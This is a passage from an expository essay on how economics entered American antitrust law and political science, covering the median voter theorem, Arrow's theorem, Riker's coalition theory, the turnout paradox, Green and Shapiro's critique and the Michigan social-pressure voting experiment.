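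The turning point was *Continental T.V. v. GTE Sylvania* (1977). Sylvania, a minor television maker, restricted where its dealers could sell. Ten years earlier, the Supreme Court had treated such restrictions as automatically illegal once the dealer owned the goods. In *Sylvania*, it told judges to weigh their effects. Limiting the number of dealers reduces competition between Sylvania shops, but it may help Sylvania compete with bigger brands. Without limits, customers can look at the sets in a shop that pays for a showroom and trained staff, then buy from a cheaper shop nearby, and soon no shop pays for a showroom. The Court decided the case only seven months after Manne's first course, so the training of judges can hardly explain the decision.

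Lina Khan made the best-known attack on the new approach in "Amazon's Antitrust Paradox", which she published in 2017 while a law student at Yale. She argued that a focus on short-run prices misses the harm done by a company that keeps prices low while it makes other businesses depend on its platform. Other critics wanted the law to protect workers and small firms again, and to limit the political power of large companies. Defenders of the consumer standard replied that judges with several goals would have no principled way to choose when the goals conflict.

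Khan led the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust agencies, from 2021 until January 2025. In 2023 the agencies issued stricter merger guidelines, which also covered harm to workers. Khan's Republican successor, Andrew Ferguson, kept them in force in February 2025. But guidelines don't bind judges, and *Sylvania* was still good law that year.

### Better arguments or better funding?

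Economists might say that judges adopted economics because it helped them decide hard cases. A more suspicious explanation is that rich donors paid to have judges taught it. In his history of the conservative legal movement, the political scientist Steven Teles quotes Manne on how easy the fundraising was. Manne wrote to eleven major corporations, stressing antitrust, and all eleven sent $10,000, ten of them within a few weeks and the other a few weeks later.

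The course can't separate these explanations, because every judge who attended got both the arguments and the donors' hospitality. That would require another group of judges who spent two weeks at the same hotel learning something else, or learning economics from people with different politics. In 2022 Ash and colleagues wrote that they couldn't rule out either useful tools or ideological persuasion. In the 2026 abstract they argue that economics was especially persuasive because it is a rigorous social science. This may be true, but they didn't compare economics with another subject.

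Ash and colleagues have some evidence that the content of the training mattered. Judges moved towards the language of economics and not towards the language of law journals in general, so they weren't just imitating professors. It's less clear whether they became better judges. Ash and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Michael Baye and Joshua Wright, in which parties were less likely to appeal the antitrust decisions of judges with economics training. But later courts didn't cite graduates' opinions any more often than before. And a ruling against the EPA is an improvement only if the EPA was wrong, which nobody in this research tried to establish.

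An earlier project of Manne's suggests that good arguments weren't enough. *One Man a Committee Does Not Make* (Gindis and Medema, 2022) describes a joint committee of economists and law professors that he set up in 1965. Coase, Stigler, Alchian and Bork all joined at some point, yet the committee had no direct influence on the field. The paper attributes this largely to disagreement about the committee's purpose and to Manne's loss of interest. A decade later he had a clear programme, donors to fund it and judges to attend it, and by 1990 it had reached 40 percent of the federal bench.

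Money and organisation probably explain why so many judges learned economics so quickly, and why they were taught the Chicago version. Neither can explain why law professors were already citing Coase in the 1960s, before Manne founded his centre.

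## What did rational choice models add to political science?

In the 1950s most American political scientists either described institutions or surveyed voters. A few scholars, nearly all of them economists, instead started from individuals who each want something and worked out what a committee or an electorate of such people would decide. *Looking for a Science of Politics* (Damiani 2026) traces how these models entered political science and how the political scientist William Riker built a school around them.

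### The voter in the middle

Duncan Black, a Scottish economist, wanted a "pure science of politics". In the 1940s he started small, by trying to predict what a committee will decide when it votes on proposals two at a time.

Suppose a five-member committee has to set a school budget by majority vote. The members' favourite figures are $10, $20, $30, $60 and $90 million, and each prefers budgets closer to their own favourite. The middle member's favourite, $30 million, beats any other figure. The members who want $10, $20 and $30 million vote for it against anything higher, and those who want $30, $60 and $90 million vote for it against anything lower. The average of the five favourites, $42 million, would lose to it by three votes to two.

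This is the median voter theorem. It holds if the proposals fall along a single line and members have single-peaked preferences, meaning that each member likes a proposal less the further it is from their favourite point in either direction. The strength of members' feelings doesn't affect the result. If the member who wants $90 million wanted $900 million instead, the committee would still choose $30 million.

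The American economist Anthony Downs reached a similar result for elections in 1957 without citing Black. He assumed that parties care only about winning office and that people vote for the party whose position is closer to their own. If one party offers $30 million and the other $60 million, the second gets two votes out of five. Moving to $40 million doesn't help it, and it can do no better than tie, by also offering $30 million. This is a neat explanation of why two rival parties often sound alike, but it requires a single dominant issue and voters who turn out. Downs had trouble explaining why people would bother to vote.

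Downs argued almost entirely in words. In Damiani's chapter *The Development of Positive Political Theory*, the first full mathematical version is a 1966 paper by Otto Davis, an economist, and Melvin Hinich, a statistician. They gave each voter a loss that grows with the distance between the voter's favourite policy *x* and a candidate's position *θ*. With one issue the loss is proportional to

(*x* − *θ*)²

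and a candidate at the median cannot lose. They also covered several issues at once. If voters' favourites follow a normal distribution, the bell curve, the best position is the average on every issue. This later turned out to be an unusually well-behaved case.

### Majorities that go round in circles

Black's result can fail even with one issue and three voters, if one voter's preferences aren't single-peaked. Suppose a town can spend a low, medium or high amount on its schools.

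| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Low | Medium | High |
| Ben | Medium | High | Low |
| Carla | High | Low | Medium |

Carla wants excellent public schools. If she can't have them, she will pay for a private school, and then she would prefer low taxes to mediocre public schools she doesn't use.

Anna and Carla prefer low to medium. Anna and Ben prefer medium to high. Ben and Carla prefer high to low. Each option loses to another by two votes to one, although every voter has a consistent ranking. The town's decision therefore depends on the order of voting. If it votes on low against medium first, low wins and then loses to high. If it starts with medium against high, medium wins and then loses to low. Whoever sets the agenda can make any option win by putting it in the final vote only.

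The Marquis de Condorcet had described such cycles in the eighteenth century. Kenneth Arrow began working on the problem in 1949 at RAND, the American military think tank, where the philosopher Olaf Helmer was uneasy about applying game theory to nations. Game theory is the mathematics of situations in which each player's best choice depends on what the others do. Helmer understood what it meant for a person to have preferences, but not for a country. Arrow assured him that economists had solved this problem, but later proved that in an important sense it was still unsolved.

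Arrow's impossibility theorem, published in 1951, founded modern social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision. It concerns rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. In its usual modern form, the theorem says that no rule can always give a consistent ranking and also meet four conditions:

- It works for any rankings people might have.
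- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person always gets their way.

A standard proof uses the same pattern as the school vote. A set of people is decisive if the group has to follow them whenever they agree. Everyone together is decisive, by the second condition. Suppose a decisive set is split in two, and the first part ranks the options like Anna, the second like Ben, and everyone outside the set like Carla. Both parts prefer medium to high, so the group must as well. If the group also puts medium above low, it has sided with the second part against everybody else. If it doesn't, then low must rank above high to keep the ranking consistent, and the group has sided with the first part against everybody else. Either way, the group has followed a smaller set on one pair of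 options, and a further step extends this to every pair. Repeated splitting ends with a decisive set of one person, who is a dictator.

Arrow's theorem shows that no voting rule meeting his conditions can be guaranteed to avoid cycles. It doesn't show how often cycles occur in real votes, and Arrow stressed that collective choice still works under some conditions, such as Black's single-peaked preferences. Black thought the frequency of cycles was what mattered, and in 1969 he objected to calling a procedure irrational because it might produce a cycle once in a hundred million decisions.

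### Lobbies and voting rules

Political scientists had often assumed that people with a common interest would organise to pursue it. Mancur Olson, an economist, explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why they may not. Suppose 1,000 farmers would gain equally from a law that raises crop prices, and every $10 spent on lobbying brings them $100 in total. A farmer who gives $10 gets back 10 cents. A selfish farmer therefore keeps the money and hopes the others will pay, and if all the farmers are selfish, nobody pays. If there were only five farmers, each would get back $20 for every $10 they gave, so even a selfish farmer would contribute.

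Small groups with a lot at stake therefore have an advantage over large ones. A few sugar growers may out-lobby millions of people who each pay slightly too much for sugar. Large groups need something extra, such as cheap insurance for members only or a rule that forces everyone to join. Olson's model is perhaps the easiest of these to use, because researchers can look for such benefits and rules in any union or trade association. It is less useful for explaining why people join a cause when they enjoy marching for it.

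James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock asked in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962) how many votes a community should require for a decision. They imagined someone choosing the rule in advance, without knowing who would win later votes. If few votes are enough, others will often impose things on this person. If nearly everyone must agree, bargaining takes forever and people hold out for favours. The best rule minimises the sum of the two costs. With invented figures for a town of 100 people:

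| Votes needed | Yearly cost of decisions others impose | Yearly cost of reaching agreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | $600 | $50 | $650 |
| 51 | $300 | $150 | $450 |
| 76 | $100 | $250 | $350 |
| 100 | $0 | $900 | $900 |

Here the town should require 76 votes. For street lighting, where a bad decision does little harm, a smaller number would be enough. A bare majority has no special status in this scheme, which surprised people who considered majority rule the natural form of democracy.

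Real figures would be very hard to get, so the model is more useful as a list of what to weigh, rather like the Hand formula. It also has the same weakness as Posner's argument about consent, since people who already know they are rich or poor won't agree in advance on how easily a majority should be able to tax.

### Riker's smallest winning coalition

Riker had a Harvard doctorate in political science and was teaching at Lawrence College in Wisconsin when he read a 1954 paper by Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik on measuring the power of legislators. *William Harrison Riker*, an affectionate memoir by his colleague Bueno de Mesquita and his former student Shepsle, reports that he began teaching this sort of work. He then set out to build a theory of politics from the game theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose 1944 book dealt at length with coalitions.

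The main result of Riker's *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962) was the size principle. Riker claimed that in zero-sum games, where the winners gain exactly what the losers lose, rational and well-informed players who can pay each other for support will form coalitions just big enough to win. In Downs's model, parties wanted as many votes as they could get, but Riker thought surplus supporters left less for the other winners, because they all expect a share.

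In the example that Riker's critics and defenders passed back and forth, five players can form these coalitions:

| Size of winning coalition | Each winner gets | Each loser gets |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | −15 |
| 4 | 5 | −20 |
| 5 | 0 | (no losers) |

Any three members of a four-person coalition can double their winnings, from 5 to 10 each, by expelling the fourth. But in 1971 Robert Butterworth pointed out that the fourth would fall from 5 to −15, and would pay a lot to avoid it. If he gives the others 6 each, they end up with 11 each and he ends up with −13. All four are then better off than if the three had expelled him, so the larger coalition seems to survive.

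Riker replied that three players couldn't be sharing 33 when the rules let a coalition of three win only 30. That isn't very convincing, because the fourth player supplies the difference. Richard McKelvey, who had studied under Riker, and Richard Smith gave a better answer in an unpublished 1975 comment. They required every subgroup of a coalition to receive at least what it could win alone. The briber and two of the people he has bribed receive 9 between them, but these three could win 30 by expelling the remaining member, so the briber has a better option than paying the bribes.

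So the principle could be saved, at least for a large class of games, but Damiani thinks it lost much of its simplicity and supposed predictive power in the process. It also still applies only to pure conflict, whereas a government that passes a popular law can make nearly everybody better off.

Game theorists disagreed about Riker's book from the start. Morgenstern advised Princeton University Press to reject the manuscript, complaining that its outline of game theory was "full of misunderstandings and gaps". Shubik, who refereed it anonymously for Yale, correctly saw that Riker's contribution was the application and not the mathematics. He thought the book well worth publishing, and Yale published it.

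### Virginia and Rochester

Public choice began as a project of economists. Buchanan and Tullock (who had trained as a lawyer) developed it at the University of Virginia and later at Virginia Polytechnic Institute. They relied mostly on price theory, the analysis of how people respond to prices and costs, and openly discussed how governments ought to work.

Riker called his field positive political theory, by which he meant using mathematical models to describe politics without recommending anything. The field was based at the University of Rochester, which had grown rich in the 1950s thanks to Joseph Wilson of Xerox and wanted to become a serious research university. In 1957, no student there chose political science as a major. The university hired Riker as head of the department in 1962 and promised him the money and freedom to rebuild it.

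According to Shepsle, Riker sent his new colleagues a memo proposing a doctoral programme in game theory, decision theory and statistics. He expected a long discussion, but they agreed at once. The department created 14 new courses and seminars. Many of the early students came from mathematics, physics or engineering. Students had to learn mathematics and statistics but apparently no economics.

The department never had more than 13 teachers in its first decade under Riker, yet it went from unranked to fourteenth in the country, and after another decade it was in the top ten. It placed its graduates at leading universities, and some of them helped build similar centres at Carnegie Mellon, Caltech and Washington University. Henry Manne, who was at Rochester for a while from 1968 to set up a law school that never opened, also spread economic ideas by training people. But Manne gave judges a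 couple of weeks of economics, while Riker's students spent years learning to build models and then trained students of their own.

The Virginia and Rochester groups were friendly, and Riker followed Buchanan and Tullock as president of what became the Public Choice Society. Even so, "economic imperialism" describes Virginia better than Rochester. In a 1999 article, Amadae and Bueno de Mesquita argued that political scientists had taken up game theory before most economists saw its value, and had made important discoveries of their own. Damiani (2026), in *Conclusions*, largely accepts this historical account. He thinks the charge of imperialism fits Riker in one respect, his faith that a science of politics modelled on economics would make predictions as economists did.

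### Making game theory fit politics

In *The Role of Narratives in Transferring Rational Choice Models into Political Science*, Quack and Herfeld describe Riker's book as a translation of von Neumann and Morgenstern's mathematics for political science. The mathematics did not refer to parties or parliaments, and political scientists had to be persuaded that it applied to politics.

Many political scientists distrusted the assumption of rationality. For game theorists, rationality meant little more than having consistent preferences, which Riker considered too empty to be useful. He assumed instead that politicians want to win. This was easier to grasp, though it fitted awkwardly with the mathematics he was borrowing.

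A second difficulty was that the original theory was static. It specified what each coalition would be worth but not how it would form. Riker added a process in which leaders start with a few followers and attract more by offering "side-payments", such as jobs or promises on policy. He described this process mostly in words because a full mathematical version with many players would have been unmanageable.

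Riker then applied the model to the American presidential election of 1824. Andrew Jackson came first but had no majority, so the House of Representatives had to choose. Each of the 24 states had one vote, and a candidate needed 13 to win. By Riker's count, Jackson started with 11 states, John Quincy Adams with 7, and William Crawford and Henry Clay with 3 each. Jackson and either of the minor candidates would have had 14, one more than necessary, while his three rivals together had exactly 13. In Riker's theory, Jackson's lead was therefore a weakness, and some of his supporters had reason to desert. Four states left him, and Adams won with exactly 13.

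This account is ingenious, but a more ordinary one also fits. Clay disliked Jackson, backed Adams and became Adams's secretary of state. Riker could count the job as a side-payment, so we can't tell from this case which explanation is right. He also gave seven short histories of oversized coalitions that shrank, including the victors of both world wars and India's Congress party after independence. He chose the cases himself and described them in his theory's terms, so they illustrate the theory better than they test it.

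Later modellers changed the economics more deeply. Economists usually assume that a shopper prefers more of a good to less, but a voter may want $40 million spent on roads and object to both $30 million and $50 million. Davis, Hinich, McKelvey and others built their spatial models on such preferences, which economists had treated as a curiosity.

### Two issues and no resting place

These spatial models soon produced an alarming result. Suppose three voters must set budgets for roads and schools. A wants $40 million for each, B wants $60 million for roads and $40 million for schools, and C wants the reverse of B. Each votes for whichever proposal is closer to their favourite, measured in a straight line on a graph.

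On that graph the three favourites form a triangle. If a proposal isn't on the side between A's and B's favourites, some point on that side is closer to both, and A and B will vote for it. The same goes for the other two sides. No point lies on all three sides, so whatever is proposed, a majority will prefer some other point.

Majorities can also wander a long way. In this table, each proposal beats the one above it.

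| Roads, schools | Supporters | Distance from A | Distance from B | Distance from C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45, 45 | (start) | 7.1 | 15.8 | 15.8 |
| 54, 54 | B and C | 19.8 | 15.2 | 15.2 |
| 54, 27 | A and B | 19.1 | 14.3 | 35.8 |
| 27, 27 | A and C | 18.4 | 35.5 | 35.5 |
| 72, 72 | B and C | 45.3 | 34.2 | 34.2 |

After four votes, each won by a majority, all three voters are worse off than when they started. They would vote unanimously to return to 45 and 45, and the same series of votes could then repeat.

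McKelvey and Norman Schofield proved in the 1970s that this is typical. When policy has several dimensions, a series of majority votes can usually lead from any policy to almost any other. The exceptions require voters' favourite policies to balance neatly around a centre, as they do in Davis and Hinich's bell curve. In *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics*, Fiorina and Shepsle (1980) summed up the results as "anything can happen". In the 1982 version they added that when majority rule breaks down, it breaks down completely.

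The theorems show that such a path exists, but not that anyone will follow it. Somebody has to know everyone's preferences and control the agenda, and the voters have to take each step without looking ahead. A, for example, might guess what comes next and refuse to vote for 27 and 27.

### Is politics the dismal science?

Riker took the theorems seriously. In *Implications from the Disequilibrium of Majority Rule for the Study of Institutions* (1980), he argued that economists can predict because markets tend towards equilibrium. Politics has no such equilibrium, so its outcomes depend on who frames the question and which alternatives get a vote. He thought economics' nickname, the dismal science, suited politics better. This was a reversal for Riker, who had spent twenty years trying to make political science resemble economics.

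He spent much of his remaining career studying how politicians exploit this instability, a practice he called "heresthetics". One of his favourite examples was a 1956 bill to pay for school construction. As he told it, most of the House of Representatives wanted the bill. Its opponents, mainly Republicans, helped pass an amendment that limited the money to desegregated schools. Southern Democrats then turned against the bill, and it failed. The original bill would have beaten the status quo, the amended bill beat the original, and the status quo beat the amended bill, which makes a cycle.

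Other scholars have disputed Riker's historical accounts. *Riker and the Mathematician's Fallacy*, a blog post, objects more generally that Riker took almost no interest in opinion research. Surveys could help show whether majority preferences really cycle on issues like the minimum wage. Without that kind of evidence, it is easy to show that something could happen and come to believe that it usually does.

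Peter Ordeshook, Riker's former student and textbook coauthor, replied in the same issue of the *American Political Science Review* that Riker had too favorable a view of economics. Suppose one person is selling a painting and two buyers would each pay up to $100. If the buyers compete, the price rises to $100. If they agree to bid together, any price between nothing and $100 is possible. Economists can find an equilibrium in both cases, but they can't predict the price without knowing whether the buyers will cooperate. Ordeshook argued that an equilibrium is a property of the model, and that having one doesn't guarantee a prediction. Fiorina and Shepsle also denied that a science of politics needs equilibrium.

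Ordeshook was right about the painting, but economists can still often predict the direction of a change, for example that a tax on sugar will raise its price. The chaos theorems don't support even that kind of prediction. Ordeshook conceded that political scientists couldn't simply adopt the economists' approach and would have to help develop it.

Shepsle had already noticed that the theorems describe people who can propose anything at any time, which no real legislature allows. In a 1979 paper he studied what happens when committees handle separate subjects and members can amend only the subject under discussion. Suppose A, B and C vote on roads and schools separately. Their favourite road budgets are 40, 60 and 40, so by Black's theorem they choose 40. Their favourite school budgets are 40, 40 and 60, so they choose 40 again. Shepsle called this kind of stable outcome a structure-induced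 equilibrium.

This helped explain why legislatures don't constantly switch from one policy to another. It also gave political scientists who specialized in committee rules and mathematicians a reason to learn about each other's subjects.

But B and C would both prefer a budget of 50 and 50. The rules prevent them from proposing it, but they are a majority and could vote to change the rules. Riker had anticipated this, and regarded institutions as only a little more stable than the tastes of the people in them. *The Rules of the Game* (Shepsle 2016) discusses one response, which is to treat the rules as part of a larger equilibrium, so that they last when the people who could change them would rather not. B and C might well keep the committees if they suspect that open voting could move the budget from 40 and 40 to 72 and 72.

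## Did rational choice theory pass its tests in political science?

Downs gave a good account of how parties compete for votes but a poor one of why people vote. Turnout, which Fiorina called "the paradox that ate rational choice theory", became the theory's most famous test in political science.

### The price of a trip to the polls

In 1968 Riker and Ordeshook wrote the decision as a formula. A person votes if

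*pB* + *D* > *C*

Here *p* is the chance that this vote decides the election, *B* is what the person gains if the better candidate wins, and *C* is the time and effort voting takes. *D* is the satisfaction of voting itself, which they called citizen duty.

Suppose *p* is one in ten million and the right result is worth $10,000 to the voter. Then *pB* is a tenth of a cent. Even if the result were worth a million dollars, *pB* would be only 10 cents, too little to justify the walk to the polling station. Only *D* can then explain why people vote, so in a large election the formula reduces to the claim that people vote if they like voting more than they mind the trip.

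Critics called this a rescue. The theory without *D* predicted that almost no one would vote, though millions do, and adding *D* made it fit any turnout. The Yale political scientist Ian Shapiro, in *A Model That Pretends to Explain Everything*, complained that defenders were saving their models "at the price of rendering them banal". He said the same about Olson's idea that groups attract members with private benefits, and asked how many demonstrators choose between rallies for and against abortion clinics by comparing the cookies.

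Defenders thought *D* was a legitimate discovery about voters. In *A Theory of the Calculus of Voting*, Ordeshook (2006) looked back at the 1968 article and pointed out that nobody calls it a tautology when an economist says people go to restaurants because they are hungry. Dowding describes a similar defence by Brian Barry and Bernard Grofman, who held that people may have a taste for voting as they do for food, and that the theory should explain changes in turnout, not its overall level. Rain, for example, makes voting more unpleasant and should keep some people at home. Hansford and Gomez (2010), in *Estimating the Electoral Effects of Voter Turnout*, relied on this effect when they used election-day rainfall to estimate how turnout affects results.

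We can tell that people are hungry without watching them eat, by asking when they last had a meal, so the comparison with hunger is only partly fair. For *D* to count as a finding, somebody has to measure it or change it separately from turnout. Lower turnout in heavy rain is also weak evidence, since almost any theory of voting predicts it.

Ordeshook also said that *D* wasn't the original point. He and Riker had wanted to show that people respond sensibly to how close an election is, though he admitted that their data on this were weak.

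Another way to explain why people vote is to make *B* much larger. *Voting as a Rational Choice* (Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan, 2007) assumes that voters care about other people. Suppose the better candidate would make 50 million people $50 better off each, and a voter values a stranger's dollar at one cent. *B* is then $25 million, and with *p* at one in ten million, *pB* is $2.50. In a country a tenth of the size, *B* would be a tenth as large but *p* about ten times higher, so *pB* would still be about $2.50. This explains why people vote even in large electorates, and it predicts lower turnout in less important elections. It is more informative than *D*, but the one cent is a guess, and changing it can make the formula predict almost any turnout.

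The review *Rational Theories of Voter Turnout* acknowledges that the pure version of rational choice theory fails to explain turnout, but argues that calling this the theory's downfall is a bit strong. It describes models that include social groups and learning as more promising.

### What Green and Shapiro found wrong

In 1994 Shapiro and his Yale colleague Donald Green published *Pathologies of Rational Choice Theory*, which reviewed research on turnout, collective action, legislatures and electoral competition. A year later they summarised the argument in an essay, which also appeared in Portuguese as *Teoria da escolha racional e ciência política* (Green and Shapiro, 1995). They report there that the *American Political Science Review*, the discipline's leading journal, published no rational choice articles in 1952 and 15 out of 41 in 1992. They thought the discipline had learned very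 little from this research, because many of the models had never been tested and the tests that did exist had either failed or confirmed what people already knew.

They blamed the ambition to build one theory for all of politics, which led scholars to ask how rational choice could explain something when they should have asked what explained it. They didn't object to mathematics, or to the idea that people in politics often calculate.

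The fault they discuss at most length is explaining things after the fact. Richard McKelvey and Raymond Riezman built a model in which legislatures reward long service and voters therefore re-elect everybody. But what the model explained wasn't quite true. Senators and members of the House win re-election at very different rates, the seniority system in Congress has been stronger at some times than at others, and statistical studies had found no sign that seniority helps members win.

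Green and Shapiro also complained that the models relied on too many things nobody could observe, such as beliefs and preferences, so a failed prediction could always be explained away. Their best example is a bargaining experiment by Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer. Two players can share $14 if they agree how to split it. If they don't agree, the first player gets $12 and the second gets nothing. Agreeing brings in an extra $2, which the theory predicts they will split evenly, leaving $13 for the first player and $1 for the second. A rational first player should never take less than $12. But when a coin toss decided who would be the first player, every pair split the money equally, so the first player took $7 instead of a guaranteed $12.

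A defender could say that the stakes were too small, the players valued fairness, they hadn't understood the game yet, or the first player was afraid of getting hit. Any of these might be true. But if the theory can accommodate $7 each as easily as $13 and $1, it didn't predict either. This reminded Green and Shapiro of the Marxists who spent decades explaining why the rate of profit wasn't visibly falling.

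They gave cases of several other faults:

- Some predictions are too vague to test. If a referendum campaign raises several million dollars in small donations, one scholar can say that people are free-riding (leaving others to pay), because the sum is tiny compared with what is at stake. Another can say they aren't, because they gave anything at all.
- Researchers pick favourable evidence. Mathew McCubbins linked divided government to rising federal debt between 1929 and 1988, but the pattern came from two episodes, under Hoover and Reagan.
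- They read the evidence through the theory. Riker and others presented the 1956 school construction bill as a clear case of strategic voting. Keith Krehbiel and Douglas Rivers went back to the record, found it ambiguous, and found that earlier accounts had left out awkward facts.
- They test against feeble alternatives, such as the hypothesis that people vote at random. Green and Shapiro compared this to judging American military power by the invasion of Grenada.
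- They retreat when the theory fails. Posner argued that criminal law maximises wealth, couldn't explain the laws against prostitution and drug use, and set those laws aside while keeping the theory for the rest. Green and Shapiro imagined a physicist who found that red apples don't fall and announced that gravity applies to everything except red apples.

The complaint about Posner is especially good because his limiting where the theory applies is easy to mistake for modesty. A theory can have limits, but there has to be a reason for them other than the theory's failure in the excluded cases.

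Green and Shapiro did praise some rational choice research, including two studies that were not meant to explain politics in general. In one, Fiorina argued that higher pay and longer sessions in state legislatures brought in more Democrats, because their usual jobs had made it hard to serve part-time for little money. He tested this against other explanations, including the idea that liberals go into politics when governments spend more. In the other, John Aldrich used the 1976 contest between Gerald Ford and Ronald Reagan to study which primaries presidential candidates choose to compete in.

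### The defenders reply

The journal *Critical Review* devoted a double issue to the argument in 1995. Friedman's *The Rational Choice Controversy* (1996) reprinted thirteen of the essays with a rejoinder by Green and Shapiro, and other scholars continued the dispute elsewhere.

A common reply to Green and Shapiro was that they had compared rational choice with an ideal theory instead of a real competitor. Johnson (1996) made this case at length in *How Not to Criticize Rational Choice Theory*. Johnson, who taught in the department Riker had built at Rochester, granted "a kernel of truth" in the charges, because the theory had been developed much further than it had been tested. But he argued that one can judge a research tradition only against a rival. Green and Shapiro had suggested that norms, culture, psychology and institutions might explain what rational choice couldn't. Johnson thought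 it was wishful thinking to suppose that anyone had developed these alternatives well enough to do so.

He was partly right. The equal split of the $14 counts against the prediction of $13 and $1, even if nobody has a better theory of bargaining. But we can't say how much of politics calculation explains without comparing it with other explanations.

Johnson's own example helps his case less. Green and another coauthor had found that self-interest had little to do with white Americans' opinions about busing children to desegregate schools, but helped predict who joined protests. Johnson sketched a rational choice explanation. Giving an opinion to a pollster takes almost no effort and may impress one's friends, while protesting takes time, so only people with something at stake will bother. This is plausible, but he thought of it after seeing the result, which is what Green and Shapiro had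 complained about. Somebody could test it by making opinions harder to express and checking whether self-interest then mattered more.

Other defenders objected to the critics' view of science. *Rational Choice and the Role of Theory in Political-Science* (Diermeier, 1995) argued that the critics' standards conflicted with modern philosophy of science and with how the most successful sciences work. Physicists don't drop a good theory at the first failed prediction. The philosopher Imre Lakatos imagined a follower of Newton who sees a planet off its predicted course and suggests that an unknown body is pulling on it.

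This is a correct account of how scientists behave, but it is a weak defense of rational choice. Green and Shapiro had expected the objection, and answered that physicists were patient with Newton's theory because it had already explained so much. Astronomers can also point a telescope to where the unknown planet should be, whereas Riker and Ordeshook proposed no equivalent observation when they added *D*. Lakatos himself wanted a new theory to predict something its predecessors hadn't, a stricter standard than most rational choice theorists had set themselves.

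A related worry was that no theory in political science could meet the critics' standards. Green and Shapiro more or less agreed, and thought Marxism and other grand theories would fail too. They took this as a reason to attempt smaller theories.

The most successful reply to Green and Shapiro was that they had overlooked real tests. Cox (1999), in *The Empirical Content of Rational Choice Theory*, argued that their book was much better suited to showing faults in method than to proving that the theory had contributed nothing. Even a long list of bad studies can't show that there are no good ones. They had named a couple of good ones themselves, and Johnson noted that they conceded the value of several books on Congress, its parties and its committees. The work that survives their criticism mostly concerns particular institutions, where researchers can look up the rules and know roughly what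 the politicians want, and it gives little support to the hope for a general theory of politics.

Some theorists were already rebuilding the models to fit experiments. Damiani describes how McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey developed "quantal response equilibrium", published in 1995, because people in laboratories often didn't play the equilibrium that game theory predicted. In their version people make mistakes, but they make expensive mistakes less often than cheap ones. The usual formula makes the chance of choosing an option proportional to

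*e*^(*λ* × expected payoff)

where *λ* measures how careful people are. If *λ* is 1, someone choosing between $1 and $2 takes the worse option 27 percent of the time, and someone choosing between $1 and $5 takes it only 2 percent of the time. In a game, each player's expected payoff also takes account of the other players' mistakes. Researchers have to estimate *λ* from the data, which gives them some freedom to fit whatever they find, but they can then check whether the same *λ* works in a new game.

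### Mr. Perestroika

In October 2000 the American Political Science Association received an anonymous email, *On Globalization of the APSA and APSR* (Mr. Perestroika, 2000). Mr. Perestroika asked eleven angry questions, including why the association's journal published only statistics and game theory, and why its presidents were overwhelmingly white and male. Mr. Perestroika also asked why "poor game-theorists" who couldn't compete with economics students were representing the discipline, and added, "We are in the business of Political Science and not failed Economics."

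Many sympathetic emails followed and turned into an online group, according to the University of Chicago Magazine. Resentment had been building for some time. According to *Irrational Exuberance*, a magazine article on the dispute, rational choice theorists regarded case studies and work on history and culture as lesser inquiry, or "journalism". Shapiro worried that graduate students would spend so long learning techniques that they would learn little about politics, and that the discipline would lose knowledge it once had.

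Mr. Perestroika proposed, among other things, selling the journal separately from membership and letting the market decide. Members made similar suggestions in *Rethink APSR Review Policy* (2000). The association's planning committee had already reported serious problems with the journal that August, before the email arrived, according to *Inventing Perspectives on Politics*. The association later founded a second journal, *Perspectives on Politics*, with room for other kinds of work.

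The protest was mainly about who controlled the journals and the jobs, and it added little evidence about whether the models were true. The protesters also treated statistics and game theory as one enemy, although Green and Shapiro had complained that game theorists did too little statistical testing.

### What the neighbours will think

Green returned to turnout with an experiment. Gerber, Green and Larimer (2008), in *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout*, split *D* into two parts: the inner satisfaction of doing one's duty, and the pride or shame people feel when others might find out whether they voted. Surveys couldn't separate these or show that either caused people to vote. People who say voting is a duty vote more, but they may say so because they already vote.

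The experiment covered 180,002 households in Michigan before a primary election in August 2006. About 100,000 households, chosen at random, got no letter. The rest got one of four letters eleven days before the vote, and each letter went to about 20,000 households. All four letters told people to do their civic duty, and three added social pressure. Gerber and colleagues then checked public records to see who had voted.

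| Letter | Turnout | Gain over no letter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.7% | |
| Civic duty only | 31.5% | 1.8 points |
| Researchers will check whether you vote | 32.2% | 2.5 points |
| Your household's past voting record | 34.5% | 4.8 points |
| Your record and your neighbours' | 37.8% | 8.1 points |

The last two letters also promised an updated chart after the election. The one that listed the neighbours raised turnout about as much as a canvasser at the door. At 30 cents a letter, it cost $1.93 per extra vote, compared with roughly $20 for canvassing. Many recipients phoned to demand that the senders stop writing to them.

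None of the letters changed a voter's chance of deciding the election or what was at stake in it. Turnout still rose by more than a quarter when people thought their neighbours would know whether they had voted. The researchers had changed part of *D* and observed the effect, which is the kind of evidence that was missing in 1968. It supports the defenders' view that *D* is real.

But the idea that people behave better when others are watching came from social psychology, not from the formula. The formula helped organise the question. For instance, it left open whether outside pressure would strengthen or weaken a person's own sense of duty, and Gerber and colleagues could check. They found neither, since the letters had about the same underlying effect on regular and occasional voters.

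The experiment doesn't explain why nearly 30 percent of people voted without any letter. It also took place in a quiet primary, among people who had all voted in the 2004 general election. The researchers left out households likely to vote in the Democratic primary, which had few real contests. J-PAL's *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout in the United States* reports that a historic presidential contest overshadowed the effect of social pressure. Presumably most people who could be shamed into voting were going to vote in that election anyway.

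### Ostrom's cows

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist at Indiana University, had been combining game theory with fieldwork since well before the protest. She studied shared resources such as pastures, fisheries and irrigation canals, where Olson's argument suggests that selfish users will ruin what they all depend on.

Suppose ten households share a meadow. An extra cow earns its owner $100 but eats grass worth $150, a loss that all ten households share equally. The owner bears only $15 of the loss and gains $85. If every household adds a cow, each earns $100 and loses $150, so each ends up $50 worse off. Many economists concluded that either the government had to run such a meadow or somebody had to own it.

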